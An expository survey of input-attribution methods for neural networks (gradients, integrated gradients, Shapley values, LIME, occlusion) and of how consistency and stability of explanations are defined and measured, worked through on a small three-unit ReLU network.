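# Consistency of input attributions: when explanations of nearby or combined inputs should agree, and the case for using subsets of units

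## What is an input attribution, and what should it be faithful to?

An input attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. These parts, called features, can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that diagnoses flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. Seeing these scores helps a doctor decide whether to believe the diagnosis. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

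An attribution explains a single prediction. A feature that matters a lot for one patient may hardly matter for another. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can be accurate near one input without being accurate for the model as a whole.

The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, for instance the score of one class. A neural network computes this number in steps, through internal variables called units. A unit's activation is its value on a given input. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the values before it, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear function (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is active on an input when its activation is above zero. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives at $x$, each of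 which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature $x_i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

### A network with three units

A very small network is enough to show how the methods behave. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and three units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad f = h_1 + h_2 - h_3.$$

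The inputs are never negative, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy them. The third unit stays at zero until the inputs sum to more than 1, and then it cancels the excess exactly. The network therefore computes $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which rises with the sum until it reaches 1 and then stays there.

A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU units are active, so the network computes one linear function plus a constant. This network has two, ignoring the edges where an input is exactly zero. Where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, only $h_1$ and $h_2$ are active, $f = x_1 + x_2$, and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Where $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, all three units are active, $f = 1$, and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network with the same outputs to show how this flatness, which they call saturation,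 makes several feature-scoring methods fail.

### The main methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. By this measure, a feature matters if a small change to it changes the output. At the input $(0.3, 0.4)$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$.

However, the rate at which a model's output changes with an input isn't the same as that input's contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, however much the person invested. But if they put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the predicted capital and the second only 10,000.

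Multiplying by the size of the feature gives gradient times input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. At $(0.3, 0.4)$ the scores are $(0.3, 0.4)$.

The zero in that description is the baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent". Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. Other methods make the choice explicit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. It suggests a black image for image networks, and for text an all-zero vector in place of the numbers that encode a word. For DNA sequences,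 Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline.

The attribution depends on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the output of 0.7 at $(0.3, 0.4)$ divides into 0.3 and 0.4. With a baseline of $(0.3, 0)$, only 0.4 is left to explain, and all of it belongs to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case and conclude that both answers are valid because the comparison questions are different. The calculations below use a baseline of zeros.

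Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The two inputs never sum to more than 0.7 on the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.4)$, so the gradient is $(1, 1)$ throughout and the scores are again $(0.3, 0.4)$.

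Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Add the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

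At $(0.3, 0.4)$, $x_1$ adds 0.3 whether it comes first or comes second and raises the output from 0.4 to 0.7, so its score is 0.3. By the same reasoning, $x_2$ scores 0.4. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, so practical versions approximate it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several such versions together under the name SHAP. They define $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$, while the simpler rule used here sets the missing features to zero.

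LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input. The program makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, each with some features removed, runs the model on all of them, and looks for the simple model $g$ that best reproduces the results:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

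Here $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which features the copy kept, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of words in the explanation. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores.

Occlusion removes one feature and measures the drop in the output, $f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$. The technique goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across an image and watched the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings.

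At $(0.3, 0.4)$ occlusion also gives $(0.3, 0.4)$, as does a LIME fit with no cap on the number of features. So every method except the raw gradient returns the same two numbers, which sum to the output, 0.7. They agree because every point used in these calculations lies where $f = x_1 + x_2$, and the methods differ little on a linear function. At $(1, 0.5)$, in the flat region, the output is 1 and the methods no longer agree.

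| Method | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $(1, 0.5)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 |

With integrated gradients, the output rises over the first two thirds of the line from the baseline and is flat after that, so each feature's attribution is two thirds of its value. With Shapley values, $x_2$ contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, because $x_1$ alone already brings the output to 1. For the same reason, occluding $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged. LIME's scores at this input depend on how steeply the weights fall off with distance.

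### The usual axioms

Four different answers from five methods call for some way of choosing, and the obvious way would be a test. Sundararajan and colleagues considered several and gave up on them. One popular test alters the highest-scoring pixels and checks that the model's score falls, but the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no test that could separate the side effects of altering the data from a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, conditions that a good method ought to meet whatever the model. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

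- Completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score; a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output on every input get the same scores.

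The gradient fails the second condition. Between the baseline $(0, 0.5)$ and the input $(1, 0.5)$, only $x_1$ changes and the output rises from 0.5 to 1, yet the gradient at the input gives $x_1$ a score of zero. Occlusion fails completeness, as the table shows. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both meet all four conditions, but they disagree at $(1, 0.5)$. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and called a preference for either result somewhat subjective. The axioms rule out some methods, and for a linear model they allow only one attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that with a baseline of zeros, gradient times input is the only attribution for such a model that satisfies completeness, linearity and the zero-score half of sensitivity. They consider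 the axioms too restrictive for that reason.

### Faithful to the model, convincing to a reader

None of these conditions refers to the person who reads the explanation, but much practical evaluation of explanations does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such evaluation often conflates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a second program trained on human-written explanations may produce fluent and sensible reasons for a model's decisions, but nothing guarantees that those reasons influenced the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along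 with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

They therefore say that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have no connection to how the model decided. The example is contrived, as they admit, but any correlation between how the explanations look and how accurate the model is would produce some of the same effect.

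Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related worry about judging an image attribution by how much of it falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. A network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, in which case a high score on the leaf correctly describes the network, even if it looks odd.

An attribution should therefore be faithful to the model, not to the world or the reader's expectations. It is less clear whether it should match the function the model computes or the steps the model takes to compute it. On the square of permitted inputs, a network with a single unit, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, has exactly the same outputs as the three-unit network above. Implementation invariance requires both networks to get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues for this requirement on the grounds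 that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a stronger assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state the assumption without defending it, and the two small networks make it look doubtful, since one adds its inputs and subtracts the excess while the other measures the shortfall from 1. All the methods above give the two networks identical scores on these inputs. That is right if an explanation should match the function, but if it should match the steps, the scores miss this difference.

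Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is a simplification, so it will be wrong somewhere and a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, either for a given model and task or for a neighbourhood of similar inputs.

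The definition of an attribution, however, does not mention nearby inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau define it as a map that takes one input and one model and returns $d$ scores. Linearity and implementation invariance relate the scores of different models on the same input. So does Lundberg and Lee's "consistency": if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. None of these conditions compares the scores of one model on two inputs. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) nonetheless call it crucial for any method that a small change to the input should not greatly alter the scores if the decision stays the same, and Jacovi and Goldberg find a similar requirement behind many tests of faithfulness. The formulas do not guarantee this property. Each score is computed from one input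 and its baseline, and whether it agrees with the scores of a similar input, or of a larger input that contains the first, depends on the model and the method. The remaining questions are when the scores should agree, how closely they do, and whether agreement is any evidence that they are faithful to the model.

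## What does it mean for explanations to be consistent?

Researchers call explanations "consistent" in several senses, and a method can meet one and fail another. Lundberg and Lee's axiom for SHAP compares two models, $f$ and $f'$, on the same input $x$. With $v_f(S)$ for the output of $f$ when only the features in $S$ are present, it requires that

$$v_{f'}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{f'}(S) \ge v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S) \ \text{ for every } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x).$$

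For example, deleting $h_3$ from the three-unit network leaves the model $x_1 + x_2$. At $(1, 0.5)$, $x_2$ now contributes 0.5 even when it is added second, so its Shapley value rises from 1/4 to 1/2, as the axiom requires. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy this axiom, sum to the output minus a constant, and give zero to missing features.

Two other requirements concern one model on different inputs. Consistency in the strict sense requires that inputs with the same explanation also receive the same prediction. Stability requires that nearby inputs receive similar explanations.

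### From explanation to prediction

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) illustrates consistency with a classifier that names the type of landscape in a photograph. Suppose it labels one photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires every other photograph with that explanation to be labelled "savannah" too, whereas sufficiency requires that label for every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

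Real systems will sometimes break both rules, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure how often they hold. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation of input $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. The consistency of the explanation at $x$ is

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big],$$

the chance that another input with the same explanation has the same prediction. Sufficiency needs a relation $A(x', \pi)$, which holds when the explanation $\pi$ applies to $x'$, whether or not $x'$ received it:

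$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, A(x', e(x))\big].$$

Averaging either quantity over inputs gives a global score for the whole system.

An example from the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, shows how consistency differs from sufficiency. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule about a few features, produced a rule for a 38-year-old farm worker. In the test data, 2,364 people received this rule as their explanation, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the estimated consistency is 1. The rule was true of 7,438 people, and the model predicted a low income for 7,049 of them, so the estimated sufficiency is 0.95.

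Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, define both properties strictly, with no exceptions allowed. Sufficiency then implies consistency, because an explanation always applies to the inputs that receive it. With the probabilities $m^s(x)$ and $m^c(x)$, however, either can be larger. If the exceptions to a rule are concentrated among the inputs that receive it as their explanation, $m^c(x)$ is lower than $m^s(x)$.

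Consistency also measures how well someone could guess the prediction from the explanation alone. Suppose that 90 percent of the photographs explained by "contains a zebra" have the label "savannah" and 10 percent have the label "rainforest". A person who guesses the two labels at random with those frequencies is right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, which is the consistency of the explanation. A person who always guesses "savannah" is right 90 percent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that random guessing of this kind has an error rate at least as high as always guessing the most common label, and at most twice as high.

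Being able to recover the prediction from an explanation is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. Weinbauer and colleagues imagine a collection of reviews that all contain a comma and a full stop. An explainer highlights the comma when the prediction is positive and the full stop when it is negative. These explanations are perfectly consistent, but they merely encode the prediction, and the punctuation may have had no effect on it. They fail sufficiency because the comma also occurs in the negative reviews.

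Both measures depend on $\mu$. An explanation that ignores marsupials might work for an animal recogniser in North America but fail in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into two populations with different mixes of high and low earners and compared four explainers. Anchors was the most consistent on the first population (0.93) and SHAP with rounded scores on the second (0.89). A consistency score measured on one population is therefore weak evidence of consistency on another.

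### What feature scores guarantee

It is often unclear which other inputs a list of feature scores applies to. For attributions, Dasgupta and colleagues therefore examine only consistency.

They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores sum to $f(x) - \phi_0$, where $\phi_0$ is the same for every input, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. The proof uses only this sum, so it covers every attribution that satisfies completeness with a fixed baseline, including integrated gradients. It also covers some absurd explainers, such as one that gives the three-unit network's whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$ for every input.

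LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues' counterexample is a model that checks whether two features have the same sign. The signs match at $(2.5, 0.5)$ and differ at $(-2.5, 0.5)$, so the two points get opposite labels. Yet LIME returns the same explanation for both, giving 0.44 to the second feature and nothing to the first. This happens because LIME explains whichever class the model predicted, and a positive second feature makes "same sign" true near the first point and "different signs" true near the second. LIME therefore fits the same line in both places.

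This example depends on the explained class changing between the two points, and SHAP would also fail under that change. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, the expected score of the predicted class stays at 1/2 until both features are present, then rises to 1. SHAP therefore gives each feature 1/4 at both points, although the labels differ. SHAP's guarantee requires scores that always explain the same output. If they always explain "same sign", SHAP's scores at the second point become $-1/4$ and $-1/4$, LIME's 0.44 becomes $-0.44$, and neither method gives the two points the same explanation.

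LIME still lacks a general guarantee, because its scores need not sum to the output. Lundberg and Lee trace this to the weights in its fitting step. A LIME-style fit with no penalty for complexity recovers the Shapley values if a copy of the input that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features has the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

The copy with every feature and the copy with none get infinite weight, so the fitted model must match the real one exactly at those two points. LIME's usual weights do not require this match.

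A gradient alone isn't consistent either. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that a gradient determines a linear function only up to an added constant, so a complete explanation must also include this offset. On the three-unit network, adding the offset still doesn't make the explanation consistent. At $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the offset is zero, but the outputs are 0.3 and 0.7. A reader could compute each output from the gradient, the offset and the input, but the strict definition applies to the explanation alone.

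### Explanations that never repeat

To estimate consistency from data, one needs inputs that share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of $n$ inputs and use

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(N_i > 1)\, \frac{N_i^{=} - 1}{N_i - 1},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of sampled inputs that received the explanation $e(x_i)$, and $N_i^{=}$ is the number of those with the same prediction as $x_i$. For sufficiency, $N_i$ counts the inputs to which the explanation applies. Subtracting 1 leaves out $x_i$ itself. If no other input in the sample matches, $x_i$ contributes zero, so on average the estimate is too low.

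The error becomes small once the sample is large compared with the number of distinct explanations. One experiment used a decision tree as both model and explainer, with the path to each leaf as the explanation, so both true scores were 1. A few records were enough for a tree with 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9.

No estimator of consistency can work when explanations never repeat in the sample. The proof uses two explainers for a model that gives half of an infinite set of inputs each label. The first explainer gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second groups the inputs into pairs with opposite labels and gives each pair one shared explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of a pair, so no explanation repeats under either explainer, and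 we can't tell from the sample which one produced it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, reach a similar conclusion for explanations that each describe the model in a region around one input. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations can't check how accurate the explanations are if the regions are too small, which they usually are in high dimensions.

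Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment on film reviews shows the problem. They treated each review as an unordered collection of words, trained a linear classifier on 80 percent of the 10,433 reviews, and compared four ways of highlighting words in the rest. One of these, "top coefficient", highlights the word with the largest weight in the classifier.

| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
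|---|---|---|---|
| Top coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows are in the expected order, since the top coefficient uses full knowledge of the model and the first word uses none. But the consistency scores depend on both how well an explanation predicts the label and how often it recurs. With two equally common labels, even an irrelevant word would score about 0.5 if it recurred often enough. The first word scores only 0.37 because many reviews begin with a word that begins no other sampled review. Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the share of reviews whose explanation was unique, but if half the reviews had unique explanations and so contributed zero, the top coefficient's consistency could not reach 0.69. The uniqueness figures make more sense as the number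 of distinct explanations divided by the number of reviews.

The estimator gives a score of zero when every word is highlighted, although Dasgupta and colleagues note that both measures are then 1 by definition. For sufficiency, this holds only if the highlight also rules out any further words. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that the full text "great" also appears within "not great", so a highlight of every word can still apply to a text with the opposite label.

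SHAP scores have the same problem, because they are real numbers and almost never repeat exactly. Dasgupta and colleagues explained boosted decision trees on six datasets and tried several ways of coarsening the scores. The table gives the estimated consistency for four versions.

| Dataset | Original scores | One decimal place | Signs only | Signs of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
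| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Avila | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Covtype | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The original scores get close to 0, although the theorem guarantees them 1. Keeping one decimal place works very well on Adult but fails on Chess, where the explanations all remain distinct. No version is best on every dataset. The coarser scores are also different explanations, and they lack the guarantee because they no longer sum exactly to the output, so two inputs on opposite sides of the decision threshold can have the same scores.

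A high consistency estimate can also come from coarsening the explanations too much. Rounding LIME's scores for the bank-marketing data to one decimal place left almost no distinct explanations, yet the estimate was still 0.87. An explainer that gave every input the same explanation would score 0.82 if 90% of the predictions were the same. A consistency estimate therefore means little without the number of distinct explanations and the mix of labels.

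In *DISCRET*, Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024) measured the consistency of explanations for a neural network that estimates how much a treatment helps each individual. LIME, Shapley values, Anchors and other methods applied to the trained network mostly scored extremely low. Their own system writes a rule for each person, finds the training records that satisfy it and computes the prediction from those records. It scored close to 100 percent, as it was bound to, because the same rule always retrieves the same records. The low scores are weaker evidence about the other methods than they appear, because Wu and colleagues coarsened the feature scores to find matching explanations, for instance to a list of the most important features. This discards the sum that makes Shapley values consistent.

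### From input to explanation

Stability does not require exact repeats, because it compares explanations by distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons to want it. First, an explanation meant to be valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. Second, stability lets someone who wants a simple stand-in for the model use the explanation for neighbouring inputs too.

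Their measure adapts a notion from calculus. A function is locally Lipschitz if, around every point, some constant $L$ limits how far the function's value can move relative to how far the input moves. For an explainer $e$, they estimate this constant at $x$ by the largest ratio in a small ball:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

A low value means a stable explanation. The measure is local because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. For data where small continuous changes make no sense, such as categorical data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over nearby examples in the test set. They name no ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the measure with a radius of 0.1 and 30 sampled neighbours. A sample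 of 30 can miss the neighbour with the highest ratio, so it may make an explainer look more stable than it is. The result also depends on the distance measures used for inputs and explanations.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, measure consistency by the probability that nearby inputs get similar explanations, rather than by the worst case. They call this probability astuteness, and prove that explanations tend to be stable when the model is smooth around most inputs. An unstable explanation may therefore be due more to the model than to the explanation method.

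Stability doesn't imply consistency. The gradient of the linear model $x_1 + x_2$ is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so $\hat{L}(x)$ has its best possible value, 0, at every input. But every input gets the same explanation even though the outputs range from 0 to 2.

Consistency doesn't imply stability either, as gradient times input on the three-unit network shows. Where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, the scores are the inputs themselves and sum to the output. Where $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, the scores are $(0, 0)$ and the output is always 1. Two inputs with the same scores therefore have the same output, except that the input $(0, 0)$ also has scores of zero but an output of 0. Under any continuous distribution of inputs this point has probability zero, so the global consistency is 1. But the inputs $(0.5, 0.49)$ and $(0.5, 0.51)$ are 0.02 apart, with outputs of 0.99 and 1, and their scores are $(0.5, 0.49)$ and $(0, 0)$.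 The change in scores is about 35 times the change in inputs, and this ratio grows without limit as the two points approach the boundary.

Completeness does create a link. If the scores sum to the output minus a constant, then for any two inputs

$$|f(x) - f(x')| = \Big|\sum_{i=1}^d \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\big)\Big| \le \sqrt{d}\;\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Nearly equal scores then mean nearly equal outputs, which extends strict consistency to explanations that never repeat exactly. The inequality also implies that if the model's output jumps between two close inputs, a complete attribution must jump too.

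### Which layers inherit agreement

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define agreement for the layers inside a network as well as for its output. Let $r_i(x)$ be the activations of layer $i$. The layer is consistent with an explainer $e$ if close explanations imply close activations:

$$|e(x_1) - e(x_2)| \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; |r_i(x_1) - r_i(x_2)| \le \beta(\epsilon).$$

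The layer is explainable if close activations imply close explanations:

$$|r_i(x_1) - r_i(x_2)| \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; |e(x_1) - e(x_2)| \le \gamma(\epsilon).$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are functions that turn a bound on one distance into a bound on the other. The first property is an approximate form of strict consistency when applied at the output layer, and the second is a form of stability when applied to the input.

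Wolf and colleagues prove that later layers inherit consistency and earlier layers inherit explainability. Suppose that the step into layer $s$ never multiplies a distance by more than $\ell_s$. If layer $i$ is consistent with the explainer and two explanations are within $\epsilon$, the activations of layer $i$ are within $\beta(\epsilon)$. Each later step stretches this gap by at most its own factor, so at a later layer $j$

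$$|r_j(x_1) - r_j(x_2)| \le \ell_{i+1} \cdots \ell_j \, \beta(\epsilon).$$

For explainability, if two inputs have activations within $\epsilon$ of each other at an earlier layer $j$, their activations at layer $i$ are within $\ell_{j+1} \cdots \ell_i\, \epsilon$. Because layer $i$ is explainable, their explanations are within $\gamma(\ell_{j+1} \cdots \ell_i\, \epsilon)$.

In the three-unit network, the steps from the inputs to the units and from the units to the output each stretch distances by at most $\sqrt{3}$. If the explanation moves by at most $\gamma(\epsilon)$ when the activations move by $\epsilon$, it moves by at most $\gamma(1.74\,\epsilon)$ when the inputs move by $\epsilon$. In a deep network, the product of many such factors can be enormous, in which case the theorem guarantees very little.

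Consistency with a later layer doesn't imply consistency with an earlier one, because networks discard information on the way to the output. The inputs $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ both give the output 1, but the activations of the three units are $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. An "explanation" that merely repeats the output is consistent with the output but not with the units. Consistency with an early layer is therefore a stronger requirement, and a more relevant one if an explanation should match the steps of the computation.

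Wolf and colleagues also show that the gradients of the predicted class's score are close for two inputs if a layer's activations are close and the derivatives of those activations with respect to the input are close. The proof assumes that the network's derivatives change smoothly. ReLU networks violate this assumption at the borders between linear regions. In the three-unit network, the gradient jumps from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$ at one of these borders.

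They call an explanation "complete" if any information in the input that is independent of the explanation is of no use for predicting the output. The word does not refer here to scores that sum to the output. They prove that, for models with two classes, an explanation is also complete if one can recover the prediction from it with few errors, so the comma and the full stop would count as complete.

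### What agreement assumes about the model's reasoning

The definitions of consistency and stability don't involve how the model reached its prediction, so using either property to test faithfulness requires a further assumption. For stability tests, Jacovi and Goldberg call this the prediction assumption, which says that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Such a test is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because one such pair is enough to fail a method, while a pass would require checking a very large number of pairs or even the whole input space.

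Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the prediction assumption from the model assumption, which compares two models, as implementation invariance does. Heatmaps rely on a further assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The three-unit network violates this independence in its flat region, for example at $(1, 0.5)$, because $x_2$ contributes 0.5 if $x_1$ is absent and nothing if $x_1$ is already present. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend the heatmap assumption or the prediction assumption.

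The prediction assumption is hard to apply even to the two inputs $(0.5, 0.49)$ and $(0.5, 0.51)$. The outputs differ by 0.01, and the third unit's activation rises only from 0 to 0.01. By that standard the reasoning is nearly the same, and gradient times input fails the test because its scores drop to zero. Integrated gradients passes, with scores that move from $(0.5, 0.49)$ to about $(0.495, 0.505)$. But below the boundary the output rises with either input, and above it the output does not rise. If "reasoning" includes how the network responds to a further increase, the model's reasoning differs at the two inputs, and a faithful explanation should show the difference.

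## When should two nearby inputs get the same explanation?

"The film was great" and "The film was not great" differ by one word. A good sentiment model gives them opposite predictions, and a faithful attribution has to treat "great" differently in the two sentences. If "nearby" means only that the inputs differ a little, a stability test will count this difference as a fault in the explanation method.

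Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, restrict the Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to inputs with the same prediction, but show that a model can still process two such inputs differently, even when they are close together. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and moved some test points slightly. Every moved point kept its predicted class, but for some of them the network's activations were far from those for the original point and close to those for the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanation should change in such cases because the model's behaviour has changed.

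### Dividing by the change in the model

They therefore measure the change in the explanation against three different quantities. For an input $x$, take the largest value of

$$\frac{\left\| \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class. The division by $e(x)$ is feature by feature, so the numerator is a relative change, which allows a comparison between methods whose scores have very different sizes. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The three versions differ in $D$:

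- Relative input stability: $D = \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p$
- Relative representation stability: $D = \left\| \dfrac{r(x) - r(x')}{r(x)} \right\|_p$, where $r(x)$ is the list of activations in a hidden layer
- Relative output stability: $D = \| h(x) - h(x') \|_p$, where $h(x)$ is the list of logits, the class scores before their conversion into probabilities

Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. Under the input version, an explanation may change a lot only if the input does. The representation version also allows a large change when a tiny difference in the input produces very different activations, as in the circles example. The output version allows a large change when the logits change, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

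These allowances don't cover the most awkward case in the three-unit network. Between $(0.5, 0.49)$ and $(0.5, 0.51)$, where the scores from gradient times input drop to zero, the activations move by 0.022 and the output by 0.01. Relative distances break down here because the third unit's activation at the first input is zero. With plain distances, the representation and output ratios are about 31 and 70, compared with 35 for the input. The activations and outputs of a ReLU network change continuously, but its gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions, so all three ratios become very large near a border for any explanation that follows the gradient. The ratios account for how far the activations move, but not for whether a unit has switched on.

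The three ratios are also linked. If a layer's activations never move more than $L_1$ times as far as the input, the input ratio is at most $L_1$ times the representation ratio, up to a constant. A similar bound connects the representation ratio to the output ratio. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the first bound held everywhere and averaged 233 percent above the measured value.

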